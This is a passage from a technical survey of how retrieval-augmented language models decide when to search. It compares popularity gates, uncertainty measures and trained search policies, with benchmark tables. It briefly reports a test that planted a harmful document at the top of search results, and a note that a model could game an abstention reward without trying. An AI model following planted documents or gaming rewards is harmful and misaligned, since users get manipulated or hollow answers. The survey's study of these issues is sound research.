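|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 20.1 | 23.7 | 32.7 | 22.6 | 29.7 | 35.3 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 28.5 | 28.9 | 41.7 | 24.4 | 29.7 | 35.0 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 33.3 | 37.4 | 46.8 | 22.0 | 29.5 | 41.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 29.5 | 12.9 | 38.4 | 20.3 | 22.7 | 36.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 26.4 | 23.0 | 50.0 | 21.6 | 31.0 | 41.6 |
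| GPT-4.1 | 54.7 | 60.0 | 64.6 | 40.1 | 38.8 | 48.2 |
| GPT-5-chat | 50.1 | 51.0 | 59.7 | 37.7 | 42.9 | 48.4 |

QuCo-RAG also beat every other method in the comparison, including several that use the model's own uncertainty to decide whether to retrieve. With the OLMo-2 models, it led the best alternative by 5 to 12 points.

More searching doesn't explain the gain. With OLMo-2-7B, QuCo-RAG averaged 2.6 searches per 2Wiki question, while a system that searched after every sentence averaged five and scored only 21.1%.

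The question check most resembles a popularity gate. Used alone with OLMo-2-7B on 2Wiki, it triggered a search for about three-quarters of the questions and scored 27.6%, compared with 23.7% for searching every time. The claim check, which examines the answer instead, scored higher alone, at 30.2%. When both checks were used, raising the question check's threshold from 1,000 to as much as 10 million changed the score by at most half a point.

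A single search beat no retrieval in six of eight frequency groups, including the two most frequent, so this test didn't show the usual pattern of retrieval helping with rare subjects and hurting with popular ones. However, each group had only 66 to 198 questions, and OLMo-2-7B is a fairly small model. The questions also depend on people and things they don't name. For example, the fame of the film *Polish-Russian War* is a poor guide to how well a model knows the director's mother.

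The claim check misses many errors because two names can appear together in the training text without having the relation the model states. In a sample of wrong answers, the check caught only about half of the false sentences, and this was true of 59% to 68% of those it missed. Searching the text for the whole claim as a phrase raised detection to 77%–81% and added just over two points to the scores, but it required 39% to 51% more searches. Aliases can cause the opposite mistake, since a true claim about "NYC" may look unsupported if the text uses "New York City".

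A full local copy of the index also takes 28 terabytes of disk space, a good deal more than a table of page views.

### Why web search scored worse than memory

Min and colleagues also let the two GPT models use OpenAI's built-in web search. Both models did worse on exact matches than they did without retrieval. The researchers also reported F1, which gives partial credit for words shared with the accepted answer.

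| | 2Wiki: exact match | 2Wiki: F1 | HotpotQA: exact match | HotpotQA: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, no retrieval | 54.7 | 69.9 | 40.1 | 56.1 |
| GPT-4.1, web search | 42.9 | 63.2 | 8.9 | 16.8 |
| GPT-5-chat, no retrieval | 50.1 | 67.0 | 37.7 | 54.5 |
| GPT-5-chat, web search | 48.3 | 69.8 | 19.8 | 33.6 |

Min and colleagues suggest that the web results were noisy and that the models' search skills weren't suited to such complex questions. Their scoring may be another reason. On 2Wiki, web search lowered GPT-5-chat's exact-match score but raised its F1, which suggests that some answers were right but worded differently. On HotpotQA, both measures fell steeply. A drop from 40.1% to 8.9% seems too large to blame on bad search results alone, and longer answers would lower both scores. The benchmarks date from 2018 and 2020, so the live web may also have newer answers than the accepted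 ones.

These results are therefore weak evidence that web search makes models less accurate. On facts that have changed recently, the effect is strongly positive.

### Famous facts that have changed

Popularity can predict whether a model has learned a fact, but not whether the fact is still true. *EvoWiki* (2024), a benchmark of changing knowledge, sorts facts by whether they stayed the same, changed or first appeared after a model's training cutoff, and records popularity as a separate attribute.

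PopQA could hardly have exposed this problem, because most of its relations, such as a film's director or a person's birthplace, are permanent. Company heads, football coaches and heads of government change, and they are often famous enough for a popularity gate to skip the search. News of a change may also send more readers to the Wikipedia page, making the gate less likely to retrieve just when the model's answer has become wrong.

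*Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) tested models on 225 facts that had changed after February 16, 2026, the latest training cutoff the models reported, in areas including sports, finance and medicine. Without search, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna got 23.3% of the open questions right. Given a fixed set of search results that always included a page with the current answer, it got 91.8% right, and the other models scored between 85.8% and 95.4%. The figures with search leave out questions that a model declined to answer, but a gain of nearly 70 points probably far outweighs the time and money a search takes.

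QuCo-RAG's counts have the same weakness. A former chief executive's name appears alongside the company's in many old documents, so an outdated claim passes the check. A correct claim about the successor may have a count of zero and trigger a search. Min and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed text collection can't verify later events and recommend updating the index regularly.

Models can keep giving outdated answers even when their training text includes the change. In *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on 8,746 changes of office-holder between 2010 and 2024. Each model gave the old holder a higher probability than the new one in 53% to 54% of cases.

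The model often had not learned the new name well enough to produce it. When it had, it still favored the old name in 4% to 10% of cases unless the question specified a date. The problem was most common for heads of state (7% to 24%), who are among the best-known people in the test. This may be because a long-serving leader appears in far more training text than a recent successor, though the researchers tested this only indirectly.

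Adding a date to the prompt recovered the newer name in 61% to 81% of these cases, without any search. The form of the question also seems to matter. *ViAdminShift* (2026), a benchmark built on Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform, cites an earlier finding that models often pick the current answer from a list of options but give an outdated one when answering in their own words.

A gate that uses the model's confidence won't reliably catch outdated answers either. *The Geometry of Forgetting* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Llama-2 naming Thomas Tuchel as the coach of Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, when the coach was Luis Enrique. Across six models, 55% of such answers passed a screen for uncertainty, and 31% had higher confidence than the typical correct answer.

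The researchers had more success with a classifier trained on the models' internal activations to recognize changed facts. Given one changed and one unchanged fact, it ranked the changed one higher 83% to 95% of the time, where 50% is chance. A model can't contain news from after its training, so the classifier must rely on indirect signs. The researchers' tests suggest it detects competition between several possible office-holders. That could still be useful to a gate, since an office with many past holders is likely to change holders again.

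A simpler remedy is to search whenever the question is about something that changes often, however popular the subject is. Adaptive Retrieval already has a separate threshold for each relation, so a developer could set the one for "chief executive" so high that the system always retrieves. Tuning wouldn't have set the thresholds that high in the 2022 study, because the researchers used a fixed set of answers.

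Even when a system searches, it still has to read what it finds. In August 2026, Walters and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Luna whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. It ran one search, received 18 results, opened none of them and said he was, citing an old article on PayPal's site. Enrique Lores had replaced him on March 1. In the controlled tests, 6.4% of answers were outdated when a model relied only on the previews in the search results, compared with 1.3% when it opened a page and cited it.

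## Deciding by the model's own uncertainty

When BERT-large wrongly ranked Rome first as the birthplace of Francesco Bartolomeo Conti, it gave Rome a probability of only about one in six. A gate based on such probabilities would have triggered a search without having to identify Conti or look up his page views. It could also distinguish obscure facts about a famous person from well-known ones, which a gate based on page views can't do. But the model usually has to start answering before the gate can decide whether to search.

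### Measuring uncertainty

A model writes one token at a time, and at each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. The simplest signal is the probability of the token it chose. Another is the *entropy* of the whole distribution, which is near zero when one token has almost all the probability and rises as the probability spreads out:

H = −Σ p(v) · ln p(v)

A third signal, the *margin*, compares only the two most likely tokens. Wang, Wei and Ling (2025), in *Retrieval as a Decision*, convert the gap g between their logits (the raw scores behind the probabilities) into a number between 0 and 1. If p₁ and p₂ are the two probabilities, this works out as

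margin score = exp(−g / 3) = (p₂ / p₁)^(1/3)

| Probabilities of the next token (invented) | Top probability | Entropy | Margin score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| 0.50, and fifty others at 0.01 each | 0.50 | 2.65 | 0.27 |
| 0.98 and 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.27 |

The signals can rank cases differently, with a near tie between two candidates getting the highest margin score and a clear favorite with many unlikely alternatives getting the highest entropy.

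A system can also sample several answers and see whether they agree, which works even when a provider doesn't reveal probabilities. Suppose it asks five times where an obscure composer was born, and the model answers Florence, Rome, Florence, Siena and Florence. The most common answer has three votes out of five, so

disagreement = 1 − 3/5 = 0.4

If the threshold is 0.3, the system searches. With four votes for Florence, the score would be 0.2, so the system would answer "Florence" without searching.

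Five samples give only a rough estimate. A model that names Florence 70% of the time will name it in at least four of five samples in about 53% of runs, so this gate would trigger a search for the same question about half the time. The gate also has to count "Florence" and "Florence, Italy" as one answer. *Semantic entropy* handles this by grouping answers by meaning before measuring how spread out they are.

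Other gates ask the model to state its confidence as a number, or measure patterns in its internal activations.

### Gates from 2023 and 2024

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation*, introduced FLARE, which decides sentence by sentence while the model writes a longer answer:

1. The model drafts the next sentence without retrieved text.
2. If every token in the draft has a probability above a threshold, the system keeps the sentence.
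3. Otherwise, the system removes the improbable tokens, searches with the rest, and has the model rewrite the sentence using the results.

Removing tokens keeps a wrong guess out of the search. If the model drafts "Joe Biden attended the University of Pennsylvania", searching for the whole sentence may return pages about the wrong university.

With OpenAI's GPT-3.5 model text-davinci-003, FLARE answered 51.0% of 2WikiMultihopQA questions correctly, compared with 39.4% for a single search at the start and 28.2% for no search. Most of this gain came from better queries. Searching for every sentence scored 48.8% when the query was the full draft of that sentence and 39.0% when it was the previous sentence. Searching only when the model was uncertain mainly reduced the number of searches, since accuracy stopped rising once FLARE retrieved for about 60% of sentences. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no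 questions, accuracy fell when FLARE retrieved for more than half of the sentences.

A model can also be uncertain about a word that doesn't matter, such as whether to write "a" or "the". DRAGIN, which Su, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *DRAGIN*, describe, tries to ignore such cases:

score = entropy × largest attention weight from any later token × s

The attention weight measures how much a later token draws on this one. The factor s is 0 for common function words such as "the", which therefore always score 0, and 1 for everything else. A name with an entropy of 1.5 and an attention weight of 0.4 scores 1.5 × 0.4 × 1 = 0.6. When a score passes the threshold, the system cuts the text off at that token and searches with the earlier words that had the highest attention weights.

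Jeong, Baek and colleagues (March 2024) argued in *Adaptive-RAG* that a popularity threshold is too simple for questions that need several facts. They trained a small classifier to choose between no search, one search and repeated searches before the model answers. To label the training questions, they tried all three and recorded the simplest one that gave a right answer. If all three failed, they assigned one search to questions from single-fact datasets and repeated searches to the rest. The labels depend on what a particular model could answer, so a new model may need a new classifier.

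*SeaKR* (Yao, Qi and colleagues, June 2024) measures how closely the model's internal activations agree across 20 sampled continuations. It records the activations in the model's middle layer at the end of each continuation. The uncertainty score is the determinant of a matrix that compares every pair of these activation vectors. For two vectors of length 1, it would be 1 − c², where c is their cosine similarity, so a similarity of 0.9 gives 0.19 and a similarity of 0.5 gives 0.75. Different wordings of the same answer, such as "Florence" and "Florence, Italy", should have similar activations, so they should not be counted as disagreement.

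SeaKR also uses this score to choose among three retrieved passages, keeping the one that leaves the model least uncertain. Yao and colleagues found that choosing passages this way improved accuracy more than the gate did. But a page about the wrong Michael Shelley could make a model very certain of the wrong occupation.

### Deciding from the first 20 tokens

TARG, which Wang and colleagues proposed in November 2025, needs no training and decides once per question whether to retrieve. The model writes the first 20 tokens of an answer without retrieved text, and the system averages an uncertainty score over them. If the average is above the threshold, the system retrieves five passages and the model uses them to answer. The table shows results with the margin score.

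| | Never retrieve | Always retrieve | TARG | Questions TARG retrieved for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, TriviaQA | 60.8% | 57.6% | 62.2% | 33.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, PopQA | 20.0% | 14.6% | 23.0% | 12.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Natural Questions | 38.8% | 37.4% | 39.6% | 30.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TriviaQA | 80.8% | 67.6% | 83.8% | 0.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PopQA | 35.2% | 24.8% | 36.6% | 10.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Natural Questions | 53.8% | 48.6% | 57.6% | 0.8% |

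Some of these gains can't come from retrieval. Searching for 0.1% of questions can raise accuracy by at most 0.1 points, but Llama's score on TriviaQA rose by three points, so something else must have differed between the runs with and without the gate. The same problem affects Qwen on PopQA. TARG scored 22.6% there with almost no retrieval, so searching for 12.4% of questions added only about 0.4 points. It is safer to conclude that TARG avoided most of the harm from always retrieving, which never retrieving also avoids.

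Retrieved passages did much more harm here than in the 2022 study, where they raised GPT-3's PopQA score by seven points. Weak retrieval is a likely reason, since Wang and colleagues used an off-the-shelf retriever on part of Wikipedia. They cite a system that scores 57.6% on PopQA using a trained ranker and a Llama 3 model of about the same size. With passages that good, a gate should trigger searches much more often.

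Wang and colleagues recommend using the margin rather than entropy. With Llama, their entropy gate retrieved for 76% of PopQA questions and scored 28.8%. They argue that chat training concentrates a model's probabilities on a few tokens, which makes entropy less informative. But when retrieved passages usually lower the score, any gate looks better if it retrieves less often. Comparing the signals at the same retrieval rate would show more clearly which one better identifies the questions where retrieval helps.

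Results in this setup depend heavily on the threshold. Thresholds tuned on Natural Questions gave scores 5 to 15 points lower on TriviaQA and PopQA than thresholds tuned on those datasets. Asking Llama to think step by step raised its retrieval rate on Natural Questions from 45% to 76% at the same threshold.

### Simple measures against elaborate systems

*Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?* (Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk et al., 2025) compared 35 methods, including 27 general-purpose uncertainty measures as well as FLARE, DRAGIN, Adaptive-RAG and SeaKR. The study used Llama-3.1-8B, BM25 retrieval and 500 questions from each of six datasets. Most questions in Natural Questions (NQ), SQuAD and TriviaQA need one fact, while those in 2Wiki, HotpotQA and MuSiQue need several. *LLM-Independent Adaptive RAG* (Marina, Ivanov et al., 2025) later tested a popularity gate in the same setup.

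| Share of answers correct (%) | NQ | SQuAD | TriviaQA | 2Wiki | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | Model calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never retrieve | 44.6 | 17.6 | 63.6 | 31.8 | 28.6 | 10.6 | 1 |
| Always retrieve | 49.6 | 31.2 | 61.0 | 37.4 | 41.0 | 10.0 | 1 |
| Popularity | 49.8 | 31.2 | 63.2 | 35.6 | 41.0 | 10.0 | 1 |
| Highest token entropy | 50.6 | 31.2 | 65.0 | 37.6 | 41.4 | 10.0 | 1.2–2.0 |
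| FLARE | 45.0 | 23.8 | 64.8 | 42.4 | 37.2 | 9.0 | 2.1–5.1 |
| Adaptive-RAG | 49.6 | 28.6 | 62.8 | 45.4 | 41.4 | 14.0 | 1.5–5.2 |
| DRAGIN | 48.0 | 29.8 | 66.6 | 45.6 | 43.0 | 13.4 | 4.1–6.3 |
| SeaKR | 40.6 | 26.8 | 65.6 | 39.8 | 42.4 | 11.8 | 9.9–14.6 |
| Perfect gate | 60.8 | 36.0 | 73.6 | 50.0 | 46.0 | 16.4 | 1.4–1.9 |

On single-fact questions, using the highest entropy of any token in the answer worked about as well as the elaborate systems, and usually better, with far fewer model calls. Each dataset had only 500 questions, so differences of a point or two mean little.

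The elaborate systems did better on questions that need several facts, and DRAGIN led simple entropy by eight points on 2Wiki. The gain likely comes from searching about three times per question, since each search can use what the model has written so far. DRAGIN's ability to detect wrong answers can't explain it. When a question the model answered correctly unaided was paired with one it got wrong, DRAGIN's score picked out the wrong answer only 46% of the time on 2Wiki, compared with 50% by chance.

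A poorly chosen threshold did less damage here than in the TARG tests. Gates trained on one dataset and used on another usually lost less than 4% of their accuracy, probably because always retrieving already worked well on most of these datasets, so an unnecessary search did little harm.

### Uncertainty or popularity?

The popularity and entropy gates scored within about two points of each other on every dataset in the table. But the popularity gate mostly applied whichever fixed policy suited each dataset, retrieving for 84% to 100% of questions on five datasets and for 15% on TriviaQA. The entropy gate behaved similarly, except on Natural Questions.

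Marina and colleagues trained gates on uncertainty together with popularity, word frequency, question type and other features, but combining them didn't help much. On Natural Questions, the full combination scored 47.6%, three points below entropy alone. Combining features raised accuracy only on MuSiQue, by one or two points. They conclude that the features mostly substitute for each other, since a model tends to be uncertain about the same questions the other features mark as hard.

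This doesn't answer the question for rare facts, because PopQA wasn't among the six datasets and Natural Questions leans toward well-known subjects. In principle, popularity can flag obscure subjects even when the model is wrongly confident, while uncertainty can flag obscure facts about famous subjects. In the QuCo-RAG results, counts from the training text worked better than uncertainty, although the more useful half of that system checked the claims in the answer rather than the popularity of the subject.

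### Asking a model how confident it is

A system can also ask the model whether it needs to search. In *Decide Then Retrieve* (Chen, Qi and colleagues, 2026), Qwen2.5-7B requested a search on only 0.1% of questions, although it answered 22.8% correctly without one. The 72-billion-parameter version requested one on 51.4%.

If a model gives its confidence as a number, the system can search whenever that number falls below an adjustable threshold. *Beyond Self-Knowledge* (Sah, Zhang and Lian, 2026) tested this with GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model gave a provisional answer and a confidence between 0 and 1 for 3,000 questions from the same six datasets, and the thresholds were chosen on separate questions. For GPT-5.5 and Gemini, the best rule was to search unless the confidence was 1. For Claude, the threshold was 0.9.

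| Average over the three models | F1 | Passages per question | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never retrieve | 40.1 | 0 | 529 |
| Always retrieve | 46.7 | 4.97 | 1,202 |
| Retrieve at low confidence | 48.3 | 3.95 | 1,540 |
| Better of the two fixed policies for each question | 52.3 | 3.97 | 1,055 |

The gate used 20% fewer passages than always retrieving but 28% more tokens, because asking for the provisional answer used more tokens than skipping passages saved. The gate therefore makes more sense when searches are expensive or slow than when running the model is the main expense.

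The 1.6-point gain over always retrieving is weak evidence for the gate. On 2Wiki, GPT-5.5 searched for every question under both policies, yet it scored 1.5 points higher with the gate. On Natural Questions, the gated model skipped the search for 1.2% of questions and gained 3.4 points, more than those questions could contribute. Random variation or differences between the prompts must explain part of the result. After correcting for multiple tests, Sah and colleagues found a significant difference in only three of 18 combinations of model and dataset, and one of those favored always retrieving.

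Gemini's stated confidence was far too high. It averaged 87.5%, but only 37.5% of the model's answers exactly matched an accepted one. Exact matching marks some correct answers wrong, but probably not enough to explain the gap. Confidence was more useful for ranking questions by whether retrieval would help. Given one question whose answer improved with retrieval and one whose answer didn't, Gemini was less confident about the former 63% of the time.

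Stated confidence may be even less useful in longer tasks. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps and found that stated confidence didn't consistently predict success better than the step number alone.

### Confident errors about rare facts

The main objection to all these gates is that a model may be confidently wrong about the rare facts it needs to look up. A model that guesses "peasant" as the occupation of an unfamiliar 18th-century French villager may give the same answer in all five samples, which makes the disagreement score zero. Elbadry and colleagues found that outdated answers can also pass an uncertainty screen.

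Wang and colleagues measured the share of errors a passage would fix that a gate using the margin score would miss. They took the questions on which a passage corrected a wrong answer and checked whether the model had seemed uncertain before seeing the passage.

| Fixable errors missed | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 73% | 14% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19% | 19% | 4% |

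Wang and colleagues stress that the missed errors are few, at most 6% of all questions. But on the first two datasets, they make up most of the Qwen errors that a search could have fixed. The objection looks weaker on PopQA, the dataset with the most rare facts, because both models were usually uncertain when a passage would have helped there. The count leaves out confident errors that this weak retriever couldn't fix, so it might be higher with a better retriever.

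One reply is to use several signals. Wang and colleagues report that searching when either the margin score or the disagreement among drafts is high leaves under 1% of questions confidently wrong, though it requires somewhat more retrieval. Yao and colleagues argue for using internal activations instead, because a model's output can look confident even when it lacks the fact. In a comparison by Moskvoretskii and colleagues, the score from Yao's method, SeaKR, separated right from wrong answers better than any other on SQuAD and TriviaQA, ranking pairs correctly 77% and 78% of the time. On 2Wiki it ranked only 37% of pairs correctly, which is worse than chance, compared with 68% for average token entropy.

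### When a search won't help

Low confidence suggests that the unaided answer is weak, but not that a search will find a better one. Chen and colleagues state the condition for searching as

P(search succeeds) · P(model reads the passage correctly) > P(unaided answer is right)

This is the earlier rule for retrieval without the search cost, and it assumes that the model never answers correctly after a failed search. Suppose a model has a 15% chance of knowing who directed an obscure film. If the retriever finds the right page 12% of the time and the model reads it correctly 80% of the time, searching gives only a 9.6% chance of a right answer. The system should answer unaided or decline, even though the model is very uncertain.

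Uncertainty gates estimate only the right-hand side, so even a perfect gate can trigger searches that don't correct the answer. The perfect gate in the table of 2025 results triggered a search for exactly the questions that Llama got wrong unaided. On Natural Questions, these were 55.4% of the questions, and searching raised accuracy by 16.2 points, so it corrected only 29% of the wrong answers. The figure was 22% to 27% on four of the other datasets and 6% on MuSiQue.

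Those failed searches wasted money but did not lower accuracy, because the answers were already wrong. A real gate also searches when the model is uncertain but right. In Wang and colleagues' breakdown of PopQA, passages corrected Llama's answer on 9.8% of questions where it was uncertain and turned a right answer wrong on 20.0%. Searching whenever it was uncertain would have lowered its score by about ten points.

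A model may be uncertain because it lacks a fact or because it has stored several competing answers. For example, it may never have learned who coaches Forest Green Rovers, a small English football club, but it has probably read about several coaches of Chelsea. Dey, Ounis and McDonald (2026), in *Interpretable Uncertainty for Adaptive Retrieval and Reasoning in Question Answering*, suggest searching when a fact is missing and letting the model think longer when stored answers compete.

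Dey and colleagues propose training two probes on the model's activations, but have not yet reported results for them. One would estimate a single fact's popularity by predicting how often it appeared in the training text. The other would predict how evenly the mentions are divided among rival answers. Their first experiment used semantic entropy to decide when to search, and beat always retrieving by 3.3% on Natural Questions with Llama-2-7B. However long a model thinks, it can't recall the name of a coach hired after its training ended, so a question about Chelsea's current coach still needs a search.

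## Training models to decide when to search

An uncertainty gate relies on signals that a model produces for other reasons. Developers can instead train the model to request a search itself. *Self-RAG* (Asai, Wu and colleagues, 2023) did this by adding special tokens to the model's vocabulary.

### Tokens that request a search

Self-RAG writes its answer one sentence at a time:

1. The model outputs a token that says whether to retrieve.
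2. If the token is "yes", the retriever returns several passages. For each one, the model judges whether the passage is relevant, writes a sentence, then judges how well the passage supports it and how useful it is.
3. The system ranks the candidate sentences by their probability and these judgments, and continues from the best ones.

A model that works this way has a chance to reject a page about Ali Sokol when the question is about Zijah Sokolović.

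Asai and colleagues got their training labels from GPT-4. For the retrieval token, they asked it whether finding outside documents would help produce a better response. They collected 4,000 to 20,000 labels for each type of token and used them to train a smaller model, the critic, which agreed with GPT-4 more than 90% of the time on most types. The critic then added tokens to 150,000 training examples, and Llama 2 learned to predict those tokens like any other words. The labels therefore reflect GPT-4's judgments about which requests need documents, and nobody tested which questions Llama 2 could already answer without them.

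Developers can still adjust how often the model searches by changing the threshold for "yes". If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.10 and "no" 0.30, the share for "yes" is 0.10 / 0.40 = 0.25. The researchers set the threshold at 0.2 for most tasks, so the system would search even though "no" was three times as likely.

On PopQA's 1,399 questions about subjects with fewer than 100 monthly page views, Self-RAG scored 54.9% with 7 billion parameters and 55.8% with 13 billion. Asai and colleagues also trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on the same examples without the special tokens, and it scored 48.7% when given retrieved passages. ChatGPT scored 50.8% with passages and 29.3% without. Self-RAG's advantage probably came from choosing among passages rather than skipping searches, since its accuracy fell when it retrieved less often and dropped sharply when it could use only the top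 passage.

### Rewarding right answers

Reinforcement learning can teach a model when to search without labels for that decision. The model reasons in writing and can put a search query between two markers. The system runs the search and adds the results to the text, and the model continues until it answers. In Search-R1, a widely used method from 2025, an attempt earns a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training makes the model more likely to repeat the choices it made in successful attempts, including whether to search.

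This reward gives the model no reason to avoid a needless search. An obvious remedy is to subtract a penalty λ for each search:

reward = 1 − λ · (number of searches) if the answer is right, and 0 if it is wrong

The table shows the average reward for two invented questions, with the better choice in bold.

| | Accuracy | No penalty | λ = 0.05 | λ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known fact, from memory | 90% | 0.90 | **0.90** | **0.90** |
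| Well-known fact, one search | 92% | **0.92** | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| Two obscure facts, from memory | 35% | 0.35 | 0.35 | **0.35** |
| Two obscure facts, two searches | 60% | **0.60** | **0.54** | 0.30 |

Without a penalty, the model learns to search for the well-known fact, although it takes 50 searches to get one more right answer. With the large penalty, it learns to answer the obscure question from memory and loses 25 points of accuracy.

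In theory, the small penalty gives the right result on both questions, but it may work less well in training. Many of these methods use GRPO, an algorithm that compares several attempts at the same question. In its usual form, it subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose every attempt is right, half of them without a search (reward 1) and half with one (reward 0.95). The average is 0.975 and the standard deviation is 0.025, so the attempts score +1 and −1, the same as if half were right and half were wrong. On easy questions, training with even a tiny penalty can therefore discourage searching as strongly as it would discourage wrong answers, and the habit of not searching could carry over to harder questions.

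Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of penalty on Qwen2.5-3B in *AdaSearch*, and its size mattered little. Raising λ from 0.05 to 0.25 reduced average searches per question from 0.77 to 0.67 and accuracy from 33.2% to 32.1%. Even the smallest penalty left accuracy 4.9 points below that of Search-R1. In one case, the penalized model didn't search when asked which designer is famous for red-soled footwear, and answered Alexander McQueen instead of Christian Louboutin.

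### AdaSearch

AdaSearch has no search penalty. It trains the model to answer questions first and to decide about searching afterward.

1. **Answering:** The model attempts each training question under two prompts. One tells it to use only its memory, and the other lets it search. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. Attempts under one prompt compete only with each other, so better results from searching don't discourage the model from practicing recall.
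2. **Deciding:** The researchers sample several answers from memory for each question. If at least half are right, the label is "yes", meaning that memory is enough. Otherwise it is "no". Under a third prompt, the model reasons about what it knows and outputs "yes" or "no", earning 1 if it matches the label.

To answer a new question, the model first uses the decision prompt, then starts again with either the memory prompt or the search prompt. When asked which civil parish in Lincolnshire includes the village of Southrey, it decided it couldn't answer from memory and searched.

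Lin and colleagues trained two models with 3 billion parameters on 8,192 questions each, half of them easy for the model and half hard. The models could search a 2018 copy of Wikipedia up to three times per question and got three passages per search. The alternative rewards included a bonus for searching only when the untrained model usually failed to answer from memory, and the reward from an earlier method, IKEA. IKEA gives a right answer a larger bonus the fewer times the model searched, and a wrong answer a small bonus if the model searched at least once.

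| | Qwen: seven datasets | Qwen: PopQA | Qwen: searches per question | Llama: seven datasets | Llama: PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without search | 23.1% | 17.3% | 0 | 29.6% | 23.1% |
| Search-R1 | 38.1% | 43.9% | 1.64 | 40.7% | 44.8% |
| Penalty per search (0.05) | 33.2% | 42.2% | 0.77 | 36.2% | 39.3% |
| Bonus for right decision | 34.1% | 41.8% | 1.00 | 36.6% | 41.2% |
| IKEA | 35.3% | 44.2% | 0.88 | 37.5% | 41.1% |
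| AdaSearch | 36.0% | 42.8% | 1.08 | 39.0% | 40.4% |

With Qwen, AdaSearch made 34% fewer searches than Search-R1 and took 20% less time, but its accuracy was 2.1 points lower. It beat the other methods designed to limit searching, but its lead over IKEA nearly disappeared when the models sampled answers with some randomness. AdaSearch then averaged 35.2% and IKEA 35.0%.

AdaSearch's advantage came mainly from questions that need several facts. On PopQA, IKEA beat AdaSearch with both models, and Search-R1 beat it by 4.4 points with Llama. So for rare facts, searching every time is still hard to beat on accuracy.

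Lin and colleagues also measured how often a model's memory was right when it skipped a search. The Qwen model averaged 45%, compared with 36% for the model trained with a penalty. That is an improvement, but most skipped searches still left a wrong answer in place. Searching would also have failed on some of those questions, but neither the training labels nor uncertainty gates account for that.

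The label threshold gives some control over how often the model searches. When 90% of the sampled answers had to be right before a question was labeled "yes", accuracy rose to 36.8% and searches to 1.21 per question. AdaSearch was also less exposed to malicious pages because it searched less than Search-R1. In a test that planted a harmful document at the top of the first search results, the attack succeeded 76.7% of the time against AdaSearch and 91.7% against Search-R1.

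### Different rewards for different questions

A search penalty does less harm if it applies only to searches the model didn't need. *SAAS* (2026) describes a reward that penalizes every search on questions the model can answer from memory. On questions that need a search, it penalizes only the searches beyond the fewest used in any correct attempt. If one correct attempt used two searches and another used five, the second would lose credit for three. Incorrect attempts receive no penalty, so the model can't gain by giving up early.

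Long research tasks may call for the opposite incentive. *LexiHorizon* (2026) describes a bonus that grows with the number of tool calls, up to 30, because an agent may have to reword its query many times before finding the right page. An attempt gets this bonus only if its answer earns some credit, to avoid rewarding aimless searching.

### Searching when there is no answer

*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) introduces a set of 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. The unanswerable questions ask about things nobody knows yet ("Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?"), rest on a false premise ("How many eggs do tigers lay?") or leave out necessary information ("What is the capital of Georgia?", which could mean the country or the US state). The right response to these questions is to withhold a direct answer or ask for clarification.

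The researchers call it *over-searching* when a model keeps searching after further searches have stopped improving its responses. They measure the cost of each right response in tokens:

cost = generated tokens + 0.25 · input tokens + 500 · searches

tokens per correctness = total cost / number of right responses

A response with 200 generated tokens (200), 1,200 input tokens (300) and one search (500) costs 1,000 in total. If half of such responses are correct, the average cost per correct response is 2,000. Adding a search to every response without improving accuracy raises that average to at least 3,000.

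Across nine models, search raised average accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%. However, the share of unanswerable questions on which models correctly abstained fell from 54.7% to 47.7%, and the cost per correct response doubled. More than half of the fall in abstention came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which dropped from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight averaged 52.7% without search and 50.2% with it, so the decline for a typical model was modest.

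More searching and reasoning didn't help much either. OpenAI's o4-mini improved most with its first search, and its accuracy on answerable questions stopped rising after about seven searches. Raising its reasoning effort from low to high tripled the cost per correct response, but accuracy on answerable questions rose by half a point and abstention fell by just over a point.

One reason may be that people rarely write pages saying that something is unknown. Only 13% to 22% of the documents that the models retrieved for unanswerable questions suggested that there was no answer. Models abstained about 90% of the time or more when all the evidence suggested that there was no answer, but less than 20% of the time when it all suggested that there was one. Some of this gap may come from differences between the questions, since the researchers grouped them by what the search happened to return.

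Xie and colleagues tried four fixes that need no training, using six of the models.

| Average over six models | Accuracy, answerable | Abstention, unanswerable | Tokens per correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fix | 71.4% | 50.2% | 733 |
| Tell the model that it may abstain | 69.9% | 60.2% | 555 |
| Show examples of abstaining | 69.6% | 63.4% | 584 |
| Have the model first judge whether the question is answerable | 69.9% | 61.5% | 664 |
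| Add documents saying that the answer is unknown | 70.9% | 53.8% | 736 |

The three changes to the instructions helped most and lowered scores on answerable questions by less than two points. But even with examples, models tried to answer more than a third of the unanswerable questions. The added documents helped little, perhaps because they ranked too low in the search results.

*BAPO* (2026) describes a method that rewards search agents for saying "I don't know", but only on questions where none of the model's sampled attempts was right. The method turns this reward off at some stages of training because a model could otherwise get it without trying hard enough to find the answer.

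### Keeping facts out of the weights

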